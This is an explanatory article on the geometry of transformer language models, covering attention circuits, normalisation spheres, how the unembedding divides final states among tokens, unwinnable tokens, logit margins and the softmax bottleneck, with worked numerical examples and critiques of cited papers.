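# Geometric Pictures of Transformer Attention and Output Space

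## What a transformer computes and what can be drawn

A transformer is a type of neural network. In a language model, it predicts the next token of a text from the tokens before it. Tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still commonly study, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The network works on vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. A vector of two numbers can be drawn as a point on a sheet of paper, but the smallest GPT-2 uses vectors of 768 numbers and larger models use thousands, so nobody can see them directly. Researchers instead draw them as clouds of points, as coloured regions on a plane or sphere, or as grids that show which words a part of the network uses. How far a reader can trust such a drawing depends on what the network does with its vectors.

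### One prediction from input to output

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) sets out the whole calculation in a single notation. For a text of $n$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, the calculation is as follows, with vectors as columns and biases left out.

The model first looks up a learned vector $e_{t_i}$ for the token at position $i$, its embedding, and adds a learned vector $p_i$ for the position itself:

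$$x_i^{0} = e_{t_i} + p_i$$

Each of these vectors has $d$ numbers. GPT-2 represents position with $p_i$. Meta's LLaMA models have no $p_i$ and instead rotate vectors inside the attention heads by an angle that depends on position (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025, *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*).

From then on each position carries a hidden state $x_i^{l}$, the vector it holds after layer $l$. A layer never overwrites this vector. It adds to it twice, once from its attention heads and once from its feed-forward network $F$:

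$$m_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_{h} \mathrm{head}_h(i), \qquad x_i^{l} = m_i^{l} + F(m_i^{l})$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. In most current models, heads and feed-forward networks receive a rescaled copy of the hidden state, $\bar{x}_i = N(x_i)$, where $N$ is a normalisation.

Attention heads are the only parts that move information from one position to another. Each head has three matrices that turn a normalised hidden state into a query $q_i = W_Q\bar{x}_i$, a key $k_i = W_K\bar{x}_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V\bar{x}_i$, usually much shorter than $d$; call their length $d_h$. The head compares the query at position $i$ with the key at every position $j$ up to and including $i$:

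$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. It equals the two lengths times the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so a long key can outscore a better-aligned short one. The second formula is the softmax, which turns scores into positive weights that sum to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head then averages the values with these weights and sends the result back to full size through a fourth matrix:

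$$\mathrm{head}(i) = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Because the weights are positive and sum to one, this average always lies inside the convex hull of the value vectors, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), a study of the vision model DINO, proves this, and the proof also holds for text. If the values had two dimensions, the hull would be a polygon with value vectors at its corners, and no query could move the average outside it.

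The feed-forward network works on each position separately:

$$F(m) = W_{\mathrm{out}}\, g\big(W_{\mathrm{in}} N(m)\big) = \sum_u n_u\, w_u$$

Here $g$ is a nonlinear function that acts on one number at a time, $n_u$ is the resulting activation of neuron $u$, and $w_u$ is the column of $W_{\mathrm{out}}$ for that neuron. A typical network has four times as many neurons as the hidden state has dimensions.

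After the last layer $L$, the model normalises the hidden state at the last position once more, which gives the final state $h = N(x_n^{L})$. The unembedding $W_U$ has one row per token in the vocabulary. Write $w_t$ for the row of token $t$, its token vector. The token's score, or logit, is a dot product, and a second softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\ell_t = w_t \cdot h, \qquad P(t) = \frac{e^{\ell_t}}{\sum_{u} e^{\ell_u}}$$

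The token with the highest logit is the most probable one. A token's cell in the output partition is the set of final states for which that token has the highest logit. To produce longer text, a program picks a token, appends it to the input and runs the network again.

The last hidden state is the sum of the embedding, the position vector and the outputs of all the heads and feed-forward networks. Because the unembedding is linear, each logit splits exactly into one contribution per component when the scale factor of the final normalisation is held fixed. A researcher can therefore calculate how much a particular head directly raised the logit of a particular token, but not how much it did so indirectly by changing the inputs to later layers.

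### Where a head reads and what it writes

Substituting the definitions of query, key and value into the formulas for a head shows that its four matrices only ever act in two pairs:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\bar{x}_i^{\top}\,(W_Q^{\top} W_K)\,\bar{x}_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad \mathrm{head}(i) = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,(W_O W_V)\,\bar{x}_j$$

Elhage and colleagues call the first pair, $W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$, the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. They call the second pair, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes once it attends there. They justify treating the two separately with a thought experiment in which they run an attention-only model, record all its attention weights, then run it again with those weights frozen. Leaving normalisation aside, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, because the only nonlinear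 step was computing the attention weights.

The split between QK and OV circuits also explains some odd mistakes. In a one-layer model, suppose a single head makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at". Its QK circuit matches "in" and "at" with the earlier "keep", and its OV circuit makes both "mind" and "bay" more likely when the head attends to "keep". The head cannot match each ending to its preposition, so it must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights of their small models. A plot of where the head attends would not show the problem, since the head correctly attends to "keep" in all four cases.

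Both circuits also have low rank. $W_{QK}$ is a $d$ by $d$ matrix, but queries and keys have only $d_h$ dimensions. Molina (2023) points out in *Traveling Words* that many inputs must therefore map to zero. In the smallest GPT-2, where $d$ is 768 and $d_h$ is 64, at least 704 perpendicular directions of the hidden state have no effect on a given head's queries. Two hidden states can lie far apart in a plot and still produce the same query in that head.

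### Normalisation puts vectors on a sphere

The normalisation $N$ comes in two common forms. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Sphere Retraction Normalizations*, describe RMSNorm as the de facto standard. It divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, and since that quantity equals the vector's length divided by $\sqrt{d}$, the formula becomes

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \sqrt{d}\,\frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert}$$

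where $\lVert x \rVert$ is the length of $x$, $\gamma$ is a list of $d$ learned gains, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Before the gains act, every output has length $\sqrt{d}$ and so lies on a sphere of that radius. The gains then stretch the sphere into an ellipsoid, unless they all have the same size.

LayerNorm, the older form, which GPT-2 uses, subtracts the mean $\mu$ of all entries from each entry and then divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$. As Molina explains, subtracting the mean removes the part of $x$ that points along $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$, which leaves a vector in the flat space perpendicular to that direction. The standard deviation is this vector's length divided by $\sqrt{d}$, so dividing by it sets the length to $\sqrt{d}$, as in RMSNorm. In three dimensions the flat space is a plane through the origin, and the vectors of length $\sqrt{3}$ in it form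 a circle. For example, $(4, 1, 1)$ has mean 2, so the subtraction gives $(2, -1, -1)$, and rescaling gives about $(1.41, -0.71, -0.71)$. The vectors $(8, 2, 2)$ and $(5, 2, 2)$ end up at the same point. RMSNorm also sends $(4, 1, 1)$ and $(8, 2, 2)$ to the same point as each other, because they differ only in length, but it sends $(5, 2, 2)$ to a different one. As with RMSNorm, learned gains turn the circle or sphere into an ellipse or ellipsoid, and LayerNorm's learned bias moves the centre away from the origin.

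LayerNorm's mean subtraction removes the component of a hidden state along $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$. Losing this direction hardly matters in a large model, but in a three-dimensional model it removes one of the three dimensions. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) found that hidden states in both LayerNorm and RMSNorm models had no large component along this direction to begin with, and concludes that the mean subtraction is dispensable.

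Only the normalised copies lie on the sphere; the residual stream itself can vary in length. Ning and colleagues found that its average length grows gradually through the layers of GPT-2 and LLaMA, jumps in the last block and falls back after the final normalisation. A plot of raw hidden states can therefore show differences in length that the next layer removes before it computes anything else.

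The axes in a plot of hidden states mean nothing by themselves. If one merges the normalisation's learned parameters into the neighbouring matrices, one can rotate every hidden state, rotate the matrices to match, and get the same predictions. Elhage and colleagues therefore say that the residual stream has no privileged basis. Angles between vectors, and between vectors and the directions that the model's matrices use, can still mean a lot. Neurons are an exception, because the function $g$ acts on each of them separately and a rotation would change the result.

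### Features, superposition, principal components and singular values

A feature is a direction, or sometimes a subspace of several dimensions, that represents a property of the text, such as past tense or a positive tone. On this view, a hidden state is roughly a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly the property is present. Researchers often look for features by training a sparse dictionary, a long list of directions in which each hidden state can be written as a combination of only a few.

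Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. A model can use these to store extra features, but this causes some interference, because reading one feature also picks up a little of the others.

Principal components are perpendicular axes fitted to a cloud of points. The first follows the direction in which the points vary most, and each later one follows the direction of greatest remaining variation. Principal component analysis (PCA) usually keeps only the first two or three.

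Every matrix measures its input along a set of perpendicular directions, multiplies each measurement by a number that is zero or positive, and outputs the results along another set of perpendicular directions. These multipliers are its singular values. An OV circuit has at most $d_h$ nonzero singular values, and each one links a direction the head reads to a direction it writes. Molina found a link from "Dairy" to "USDA", the American agriculture department, in one head in the last layer of GPT-2.

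### Three kinds of picture

An exact drawing is possible when the model has only two or three dimensions. In *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, Mahajne and Moldwin (2026) trained a transformer with one layer, one head and two-dimensional hidden states, queries, keys and values. Twelve tokens in eight positions give 96 possible input vectors, and all 96 fit on one page. They also coloured each point of the plane by the token that the output layers predict there. The drawing shows the model's actual lengths, angles and boundaries, but the 32 neurons of the feed-forward network appear only through their effect on the colours. The limitations come from the choice of model. Two dimensions leave little room for superposition, and the task was an artificial one about digits. Mahajne and Moldwin also note that they analysed a single training run and that a two-dimensional space would not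 be enough for language.

A projection starts from a model of realistic size and maps its vectors to two or three dimensions. PCA does this linearly. It can shrink the distance between two points but never stretch it, so points that are far apart in the plot are also far apart in the original space, while neighbours in the plot may be far apart along the hundreds of directions it omits. Methods such as t-SNE and UMAP use nonlinear maps to keep neighbours together, so even points that are far apart in the plot may be close in the original space. Molina used UMAP to draw the path of the hidden state at "one" in "To kill two birds with one stone". Layer by layer, it moves from the embedding of "one" towards that of "stone", which the model correctly predicts. Molina warns, however, that the reduction may have altered the size and direction of each step. Preprocessing also affects the plot. Ning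 and colleagues left the first token of each text out of many of their plots because its hidden states are so long that the other points would have been squeezed together. For several plots, they also rescaled all vectors to length one and averaged over many texts.

The third option is to plot a quantity that the model computes from the vectors, rather than the vectors themselves. Attention weights are the usual choice because they form a table with one number per pair of positions. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019) shows them as lines between tokens, heavier where the weight is larger, which makes it easy to see that one GPT-2 head attends mainly to the previous token. The weights are exact whatever the size of the model, but plotting them leaves out the queries and keys that produced them and everything the OV circuit does. *AttentionViz* (2023),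 which describes a tool for viewing attention across many inputs, distinguishes which pairs of tokens interact from what information flows between them, and the weights show only the first. A head may put most of its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero, and so take almost nothing from it. PyTorch's *Inside the Matrix* (2023), which draws every matrix product inside two GPT-2 heads, therefore treats the values and the weights as equally important. It also cautions that each drawing comes from a single text sample.

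An accurate plot of a network's activations can still mislead about which features matter to the network. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small feed-forward network that learned to report two yes-or-no properties of its input, one easy to compute and one hard, and got both right on every new example. The network used both properties in the same way, but in the layer just before the output, the easy one accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for around 5%. A PCA plot of that layer shows neat clusters for the easy property and no visible trace of the hard one. Drawing every step of a computation may not explain it either. The blog post *visualizing small attention only transformers* does this for a three-dimensional transformer that had memorised a table of token pairs, but reports no clear algorithm in the result.

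## How the unembedding divides the space of final states among tokens

Some models add a learned number $b_t$, called a bias, to each token's score, so that the logit becomes

$$\ell_t = w_t \cdot h + b_t$$

GPT-2 has no such biases, but many translation models do. The token vectors and biases together determine every cell of the output partition.

### Flat boundaries and convex cells

Tokens $s$ and $t$ tie where their logits are equal:

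$$(w_s - w_t)\cdot h + (b_s - b_t) = 0$$

This equation describes a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and in 768 a hyperplane, a flat set with one dimension fewer than the space around it. The hyperplane is perpendicular to the difference between the two token vectors, and it separates the states where token $s$ scores higher from those where token $t$ does.

A token is the top prediction when the final state is on its side of the boundary with every other token, so its cell is an intersection of half-spaces. Such an intersection is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. If two final states both make "Paris" the top prediction, so does every state on the line between them.

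Without biases, each cell is also a cone with its tip at the origin, because multiplying $h$ by a positive number multiplies every logit by that number and leaves the order of the tokens unchanged. In two dimensions the cells are wedges. Normalisation puts the final states on a sphere, and each cone cuts out a patch of it. With biases, the cells are generally not cones, because doubling $h$ doubles $w_t \cdot h$ but not $b_t$.

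Programs that generate text often divide all logits by a number called the temperature before the softmax. A low temperature concentrates probability on the token with the largest logit, and a high one spreads it more evenly across tokens. Changing the temperature doesn't move the boundaries between cells, because dividing every logit, including its bias term, by the same positive number preserves their order. A drawing of the cells therefore doesn't show whether a model is nearly certain or nearly undecided.

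Two-dimensional drawings also understate how many neighbors a token's cell can have. In a plane, with no biases, each cell is a wedge that borders only two others. In four or more dimensions, some arrangements of token vectors make every cell border every other cell.

### The highest logit and the nearest token vector

It is tempting to read the partition as a map on which each token owns the points closest to its vector. Mathematicians call that kind of map a Voronoi diagram. Expanding the squared distance from $h$ to a token vector shows when this reading is right:

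$$\lVert h - w_t\rVert^2 = \lVert h\rVert^2 - 2\,w_t\cdot h + \lVert w_t\rVert^2$$

Replacing $w_t \cdot h$ with $\ell_t - b_t$ and rearranging gives

$$\lVert h - w_t\rVert^2 - \big(\lVert w_t\rVert^2 + 2b_t\big) = \lVert h\rVert^2 - 2\ell_t$$

The term $\lVert h\rVert^2$ is the same for every token, so the token with the highest logit makes the left side smallest. The resulting partition is a power diagram, which assigns each point to the centre with the smallest squared distance after subtracting that centre's fixed weight. In *The Geometry of Deep Networks*, Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues (2019) derive these centres and weights for any network unit that outputs the largest of several linear functions with constants added, which is the same operation as picking the highest logit.

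When the weight $\lVert w_t\rVert^2 + 2b_t$ is positive, we can represent it by a circle centered at $w_t$ whose radius is the square root of the weight. For a point outside the circle, the left side of the equation is the squared length of a tangent from the point to the circle. Without biases, the radius is the length of $w_t$, so all the circles pass through the origin, where all tokens have equal logits.

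The partition is a Voronoi diagram around the token vectors only if all tokens have the same weight. An example with unequal weights is a model with two-dimensional final states, four tokens and no biases, where the final state is $h = (0.5, 1)$.

| Token | Token vector | Logit | Probability | Squared distance from $h$ | Squared length | Distance² minus length² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | 1.5 | 0.49 | 7.25 | 9 | −1.75 |
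| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1 | −0.75 |
| C | (−1, −1) | −1.5 | 0.02 | 6.25 | 2 | 4.25 |
| D | (0.5, 0.3) | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.15 |

Token A has the highest logit at $h$, even though its vector is the farthest of the four from $h$ and B's is the nearest. A's long vector gives it a wedge of about 148 degrees, compared with about 82 for B.

Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, derives the nearest-neighbour rule for models without biases, assuming that all token vectors have the same length. The subsequent definition of the cells and the main diagram omit this condition. In the example, that definition would assign $h$ to B. The paper also includes a theorem that puts a lower limit on how closely any vocabulary can approximate the final states, and it too assumes that each state goes to the nearest token. The margin measurements discussed below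 do not depend on this assumption, because Mabrok calculated them from logits.

Token vectors in real models differ in length. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that less probable tokens in GPT-2 tend to have longer vectors. *Geometric Properties of the Voronoi Tessellation in Latent Semantic Manifolds* (Brett, 2026) reports that in Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, the standard deviation of the lengths is less than 5% of their mean. Whether 5% is small enough to ignore depends on the lengths themselves. For two tokens with vectors of length 1 and 1.05, the nearest-neighbour rule wrongly picks the shorter one whenever the longer one's logit is higher by less than about 0.05. With lengths of 10 and 10.5, that threshold rises to about 5.

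GPT-2 also has something close to token biases, although its unembedding has none. Its final LayerNorm adds a learned vector $\beta$ to every final state, which adds the same amount, $w_t \cdot \beta$, to token $t$'s logit in every context. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* uses this amount to measure how probable a token generally is, since tokens with more negative values tend to receive lower probabilities. A plot that places its origin at the centre of the ellipsoid of GPT-2's final states has to include these amounts as biases to put the boundaries in the right place.

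### Tokens that can never win

Token D has no cell at all. Its vector lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, which means that it is a weighted average of them:

$$D \approx 0.24\,A + 0.53\,B + 0.23\,C$$

Because logits without biases are linear in the token vectors, D's logit is the same weighted average of the other three logits, wherever $h$ lies. An average cannot exceed its largest input, so D can at best tie for the highest logit, at the origin. The same holds in any number of dimensions for a token vector inside the convex hull of the others. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) credits this result to Demeter and colleagues, who published it in 2020 along with evidence of such tokens in small language models.

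A Voronoi diagram cannot show that a token is unwinnable, because every token vector is nearest to itself and so always has a cell. An unwinnable token need not be improbable, and only programs that always take the top token would never output it. D has a probability of 0.19 at $h$, so a program that samples from the probabilities would output it there almost one time in five.

A bias can give such a token a cell. If D has a bias of 1, its logit at $h$ rises to 1.55 and it beats A. Its cell is a triangle around the origin with corners near (0.63, 1.88), (−1.18, 0.59) and (0.27, −1.08). Because this triangle is bounded, the length of the final state now matters. At $(1, 2)$, which is twice $h$, D has a logit of 2.1 and loses to A, which has 3. If D's bias were only 0.5, the triangle's sides would be half as long. The triangle would then lie entirely inside the circle of radius $\sqrt{2}$ on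 which RMSNorm with gains of 1 places two-dimensional states, so no final state could reach D's cell.

D can never come last either, because a weighted average cannot be the smallest of the numbers it averages. This rules out the 12 of the 24 possible orderings of four tokens that put D first or last. The other 12 all occur somewhere in the plane. Grivas and colleagues explain that the number of possible orderings does not depend on the exact token vectors, provided there are no coincidences such as parallel boundaries. Four tokens in two dimensions always allow 12 orderings, and the vectors determine only which 12. A model can therefore be unable to produce many rankings even if every token can rank first.

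Grivas and colleagues searched real models for unwinnable tokens with a fast test and a slow, exact one. The fast test starts with $h$ equal to the token's own vector. If another token wins there, the test reflects $h$ across the boundary between the two tokens and tries again. In the example, B and C both win at their own vectors, so they pass at once, whereas D would never pass. If a token hasn't passed after 2,500 steps, the exact test uses linear programming to look for the largest ball that fits inside the token's cell. If no such ball exists, the token is unwinnable.

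They found none in seven language models, which included GPT-2 and BERT, an early Google model that fills in missing words. Of 143 translation models, 13 had some, all from a single family of 32 models with 512-dimensional final states. *Detecting and Preventing Unargmaxable Outputs in Bottlenecked Neural Networks* (Grivas, 2024) describes the affected tokens as rare and mostly noise, such as odd combinations of Unicode characters. Only two were word stems, "erecti" and the Russian for "preliminary" without its last letter. The translation models could spell the same words in other ways, so the effect on their output was probably small.

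Unwinnable tokens are rare because thousands of vectors in hundreds of dimensions tend to be nearly perpendicular. When the final state equals a token's own vector, that token's logit is the vector's squared length, while most other logits are close to zero. Grivas calculated that a layer of 10,000 tokens with random weights should have no unwinnable tokens once it has more than about 30 dimensions. For the language models, the fast test needed fewer than 1.2 steps per token on average. Trained weights are not random, however. In one group of translation models that differed only in their random starting point, 3, 8 and 366 tokens needed the exact test. Grivas warns that later language models, or fine-tuned versions of the tested ones, could still have unwinnable tokens. The test also covers only the output layer, so a token can pass even if the rest of the network never produces a final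 state in its cell.

Even two dimensions are enough to give every token a cell. If all the token vectors lie on a circle, each token has the highest logit in its own vector's direction. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) uses a two-dimensional construction of this kind in a proof. But the cells are very thin. With 50,000 tokens evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, each wedge is 0.0072 degrees wide, and for a final state of length 1 in the middle of a wedge, the two highest logits differ by less than a hundred-millionth. The proof multiplies the unembedding by a very large number to widen this gap, which doesn't move the boundaries.

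### What predictions do not determine about token vectors

Adding the same vector $c$ to every token vector raises every logit by $c \cdot h$. The softmax cancels this common amount:

$$\frac{e^{\ell_t + c\cdot h}}{\sum_u e^{\ell_u + c\cdot h}} = \frac{e^{c\cdot h}\,e^{\ell_t}}{e^{c\cdot h}\sum_u e^{\ell_u}} = P(t)$$

Adding the same vector to every token's unembedding vector leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it adds the same number to every logit. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) shows this in logit space, where the softmax gives the same probabilities for all points on a diagonal, a line along which all logits change by the same amount. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) proves the converse, that two sets of logits give the same probabilities only if they differ by the same number in every logit.

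In the four-token example, adding $c = (1.5, 2)$ to every token vector moves C from $(-1, -1)$ to $(0.5, 1)$, exactly onto the final state $h$. Every logit at $h$ rises by 2.75, so the probabilities stay the same, and C is still the least likely token, with a probability of 0.02. The shift also changes the angles between token vectors, so A and B, which were perpendicular, now have a cosine of 0.77.

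A model's predictions therefore don't determine the distance from a final state to a token vector or the cosine between two token vectors. A plot of a final state moving towards the vector for "stone", or a table of tokens with similar vectors, partly reflects where training happened to leave the origin. The equal-length condition for a Voronoi diagram also depends on the origin. In a model without biases, if all the token vectors lie on one sphere, shifting them so that the sphere's centre is at the origin gives them equal lengths.

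Many models, including GPT-2, use the same matrix to look up input embeddings and to score outputs, so shifting that matrix also changes what the first layer receives. In GPT-2, subtracting $c$ from every position vector cancels this change exactly, because the first layer receives the sum of the token embedding and the position vector.

The differences between token vectors survive the shift, and the predictions do depend on them:

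$$\log\frac{P(s)}{P(t)} = (w_s - w_t)\cdot h + (b_s - b_t)$$

*All or None* (2024) uses this relation to explain why some differences between tokens are parallel, such as those from "easiest" to "easy" and from "luckiest" to "lucky". It proves that two differences are parallel within a particular subspace when the log ratio of probabilities in one pair is a constant multiple of the log ratio in the other. Outside that subspace, they may point in different directions. Comparing differences between tokens is therefore better justified than comparing the tokens' positions.

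### Margins and the expressibility gap

The margin is the difference between the two highest logits, so neither a common shift nor the choice of origin affects it. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of the top two probabilities. In the example, A's logit is 0.5 higher than B's, which makes A about 1.65 times as probable.

Dividing this margin by the length of $w_A - w_B$ gives the distance from $h$ to the boundary between A and B, about 0.16. With more tokens, the boundary with the third-place token may be closer than the boundary with the runner-up, because the third-place token's vector may differ more from the winner's.

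Mabrok uses margins to argue that a vocabulary is too coarse for what a model represents. Mabrok assumes that final states lie on a manifold, a smooth and possibly curved surface that can have many dimensions, but far fewer than the space around it. The paper defines the expressibility gap as the part of this surface where the margin is below a threshold $\varepsilon$, and proves that for small $\varepsilon$ the gap's share of the surface grows in proportion to $\varepsilon$. The gap consists of thin strips along the boundaries between cells, and doubling $\varepsilon$ doubles their width.

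The proof also gives a formula for the rate of growth, but the formula does not hold in general. It uses a lower bound on the margin's slope as if it were the exact slope everywhere, and it counts the strip on only one side of each boundary. These errors do not affect the result that the growth is proportional.

To test the prediction, Mabrok ran six models on Wikipedia passages and collected about 1,800 final states from each model. The models, two each from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, had 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Mabrok estimated the gap as the share of these final states with a margin below $\varepsilon$. If the share is proportional to $\varepsilon$, a log-log plot of the share against $\varepsilon$ has a slope of 1. The measured slopes ranged from 0.873 to 1.117. Median margins were between 0.49 and 0.64, and 40% to 51% of the states had a margin below 0.5.

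Brett repeated the test on Qwen3.5-4B with 256,577 token positions and at first ran into a rounding problem. The model calculates its logits in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only about two or three significant digits. For logits of the size common in this model, neighbouring values are roughly 0.008 to 0.06 apart, so the margins took only 223 distinct values. Brett then took the final states and redid only the last multiplication in 32-bit numbers, which produced 238,399 distinct values. The $R^2$ of the straight-line fit, which would be 1 if every point lay on the line, rose from 0.927 to 0.9997, and the slope went from 0.957 to 0.912. Brett points out that a model running in bfloat16 cannot distinguish such fine margins. The partition the running model uses therefore differs slightly from the exact one near a boundary.

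The larger model had wider margins, with a median of 1.03 and 30% of positions below 0.5. Its top token was also much more likely to be correct when the margin was wide, matching the actual next token at 21.6% of positions with a margin below 0.5 and at 99.3% of those with a margin above 5.

### Whether linear growth is evidence for a manifold

Both authors take the slopes as confirmation of the theorem, and Brett calls the fit on Qwen the strongest confirmation so far. But the share of states with a margin below $\varepsilon$ is just the cumulative distribution of the margins. If the margins have a continuous density $f$ that is positive at zero, then for small $\varepsilon$

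$$\Pr(m < \varepsilon) = \int_0^{\varepsilon} f(x)\,dx \approx f(0)\,\varepsilon$$

This is already linear growth with a slope of 1, and nothing in the calculation mentions a manifold, token vectors or language. To see how little the test requires, draw random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.72, and ignore their signs. Their percentiles come close to those Mabrok reports for the smallest GPT-2:

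| Percentile | 5th | 25th | 50th | 75th | 95th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margins in GPT-2 | 0.041 | 0.228 | 0.487 | 0.856 | 1.484 |
| Random numbers | 0.045 | 0.230 | 0.487 | 0.831 | 1.415 |

Qwen's margins have a much longer tail, with a 95th percentile of 6.15, but still pass the test. The theorem also predicts the same slope whether the supposed manifold has 20 dimensions or 700. A very high $R^2$ adds little evidence, because each point on a cumulative curve includes all the data behind the earlier points, which makes such curves smooth almost by construction.

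The result rules out the possibility that models learned to avoid near-ties, because the density would then fall towards zero at small margins and the slope would be well above 1. A density that declines as margins grow, like that of the random numbers in the table, gives a slope slightly below 1. Brett instead attributes the slope of 0.912 to a positive second-order term, but such a term would raise the slope. Brett also says that all six of Mabrok's models showed the same effect, but three of their slopes are above 1.

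The theorem is about the share of a surface's volume, but the experiments count how often ordinary text leads to each state, so a common phrase counts many times. Brett acknowledges this difference and says the result applies to the sampled states. A small margin may mean only that two continuations, such as "big" and "large", suit the text equally well, not that the vocabulary lacks a word for what the model represents.

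Mabrok also looked for more direct evidence of a manifold by estimating the dimension of the hidden states from the distances between neighbouring points. The estimates for the last layer were between about 11 and 17, in spaces of 768 to 2,048 dimensions. This suggests that the states are concentrated near a set of much lower dimension, but not that the set is smooth. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) tested the input embeddings of four models and rejected the hypothesis in all of them. Those embeddings are also the token vectors in models that use the same matrix for input and output.

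### Retraining a model for wider margins

Brett also tried to widen Qwen's margins by training it for another 200 steps. The training objective combined the usual penalty for wrong predictions with a reward for separating the leading tokens. One version rewarded the margin directly. At a moderate strength, this reward raised the median margin by 53%, corrected 16,680 predictions and made 7,910 correct ones wrong. At the highest strength, it corrected about as many predictions but made 39,108 correct ones wrong.

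A second version did less damage. It pushed apart the top five tokens using the Fisher metric, a distance based on how the output probabilities respond to small changes. At the setting Brett recommends, it raised the median margin by 28%, corrected 16,327 predictions and spoiled 5,356. The average score on six standard benchmarks stayed at 0.632.

Frequent tokens, those that occurred at least 100 times in the text, accounted for 84% of the net gain in correct predictions, and punctuation and other formatting symbols accounted for 66%. At the highest strength these shares rose to 92% and 75%, while common words such as "and", "he" and "which" lost more correct predictions than they gained.

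It is unclear how much of this came from the reward for wide margins. Brett did not run a comparison with the usual penalty alone, and counted corrections on the same corpus used for retraining. Even without that comparison, the steady growth of margins with the strength of the reward suggests that the reward affected them. But the number of corrections hardly changed, staying near 16,300 for most settings of both versions. Brett interprets this as a limit on how many errors a change of geometry can fix, though the usual penalty, which was the same in every run, could explain it just as well. The tokens that improved most included "@" and "=", and this corpus writes hyphens as "@-@" and puts equals signs around headings, so the model may have been learning the corpus's formatting.

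Margins can widen without any change in the cells. Multiplying every token vector by 1.28 would raise the median margin by 28% and leave every boundary where it was. Brett's retraining did more than rescale the vectors, since about 19% of the top predictions changed. But it updated the entire network, including the matrix that Qwen shares between input and output, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the widening came from moved boundaries, moved final states, or a general increase in scale.

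## Which distances in the output space matter for prediction

The output partition shows which token is most probable at each final state, but not how much the probabilities change when the state moves. Two moves of equal length can change them by very different amounts, and the move that changes the logits less can change the prediction more. The effect of a move depends on how the unembedding stretches the space and on which tokens are plausible at that state.

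### The shape of the set of possible logits

The smallest GPT-2 turns a final state of 768 numbers into about 50,000 logits. Because the unembedding is linear, all the logit vectors it can produce lie in a flat subspace with at most 768 dimensions. The same happens on a small scale in the four-token example above. Its final states have two dimensions, so two of the four logits are always fixed combinations of the other two:

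$$\ell_C = -\tfrac{1}{3}\ell_A - \ell_B, \qquad \ell_D = \tfrac{1}{6}\ell_A + 0.3\,\ell_B$$

Every logit vector of this model lies on one plane in a four-dimensional space.

Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck because it prevents the model from producing most probability distributions over the vocabulary. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) shows that a model with two or more dimensions can still give the correct top token its correct probability to any desired precision, however large the vocabulary. In general, it cannot match all the other probabilities at the same time.

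Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, demonstrates the limit in a toy model with 64-dimensional final states. Khilar stacked many logit vectors into a matrix and calculated its singular values, which dropped by fourteen orders of magnitude after the 64th. The number of singular values before the drop is the dimension of the flat space that the logits span. This can be much larger than the number of dimensions in which they vary locally, just as a circle is a one-dimensional curve but needs a plane to contain it. In a second toy model, Khilar sent eight-dimensional inputs through a nonlinear layer. The resulting states spanned 40 dimensions, although neighbouring states differed in only seven or eight. A logit matrix of rank 768 is therefore compatible with the 11 to 17 dimensions that Mabrok estimated for last-layer hidden states.

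Normalisation restricts the logits further. In the four-token example, RMSNorm with gains of 1 places final states on the circle $h_1^2 + h_2^2 = 2$. Since $\ell_A = 3h_1$ and $\ell_B = h_2$, the logits satisfy

$$\frac{\ell_A^2}{9} + \ell_B^2 = 2,$$

which is an ellipse. In a larger model, the gains and the unembedding together stretch a sphere into an ellipsoid inside the subspace. With LayerNorm, the ellipsoid has one dimension fewer.

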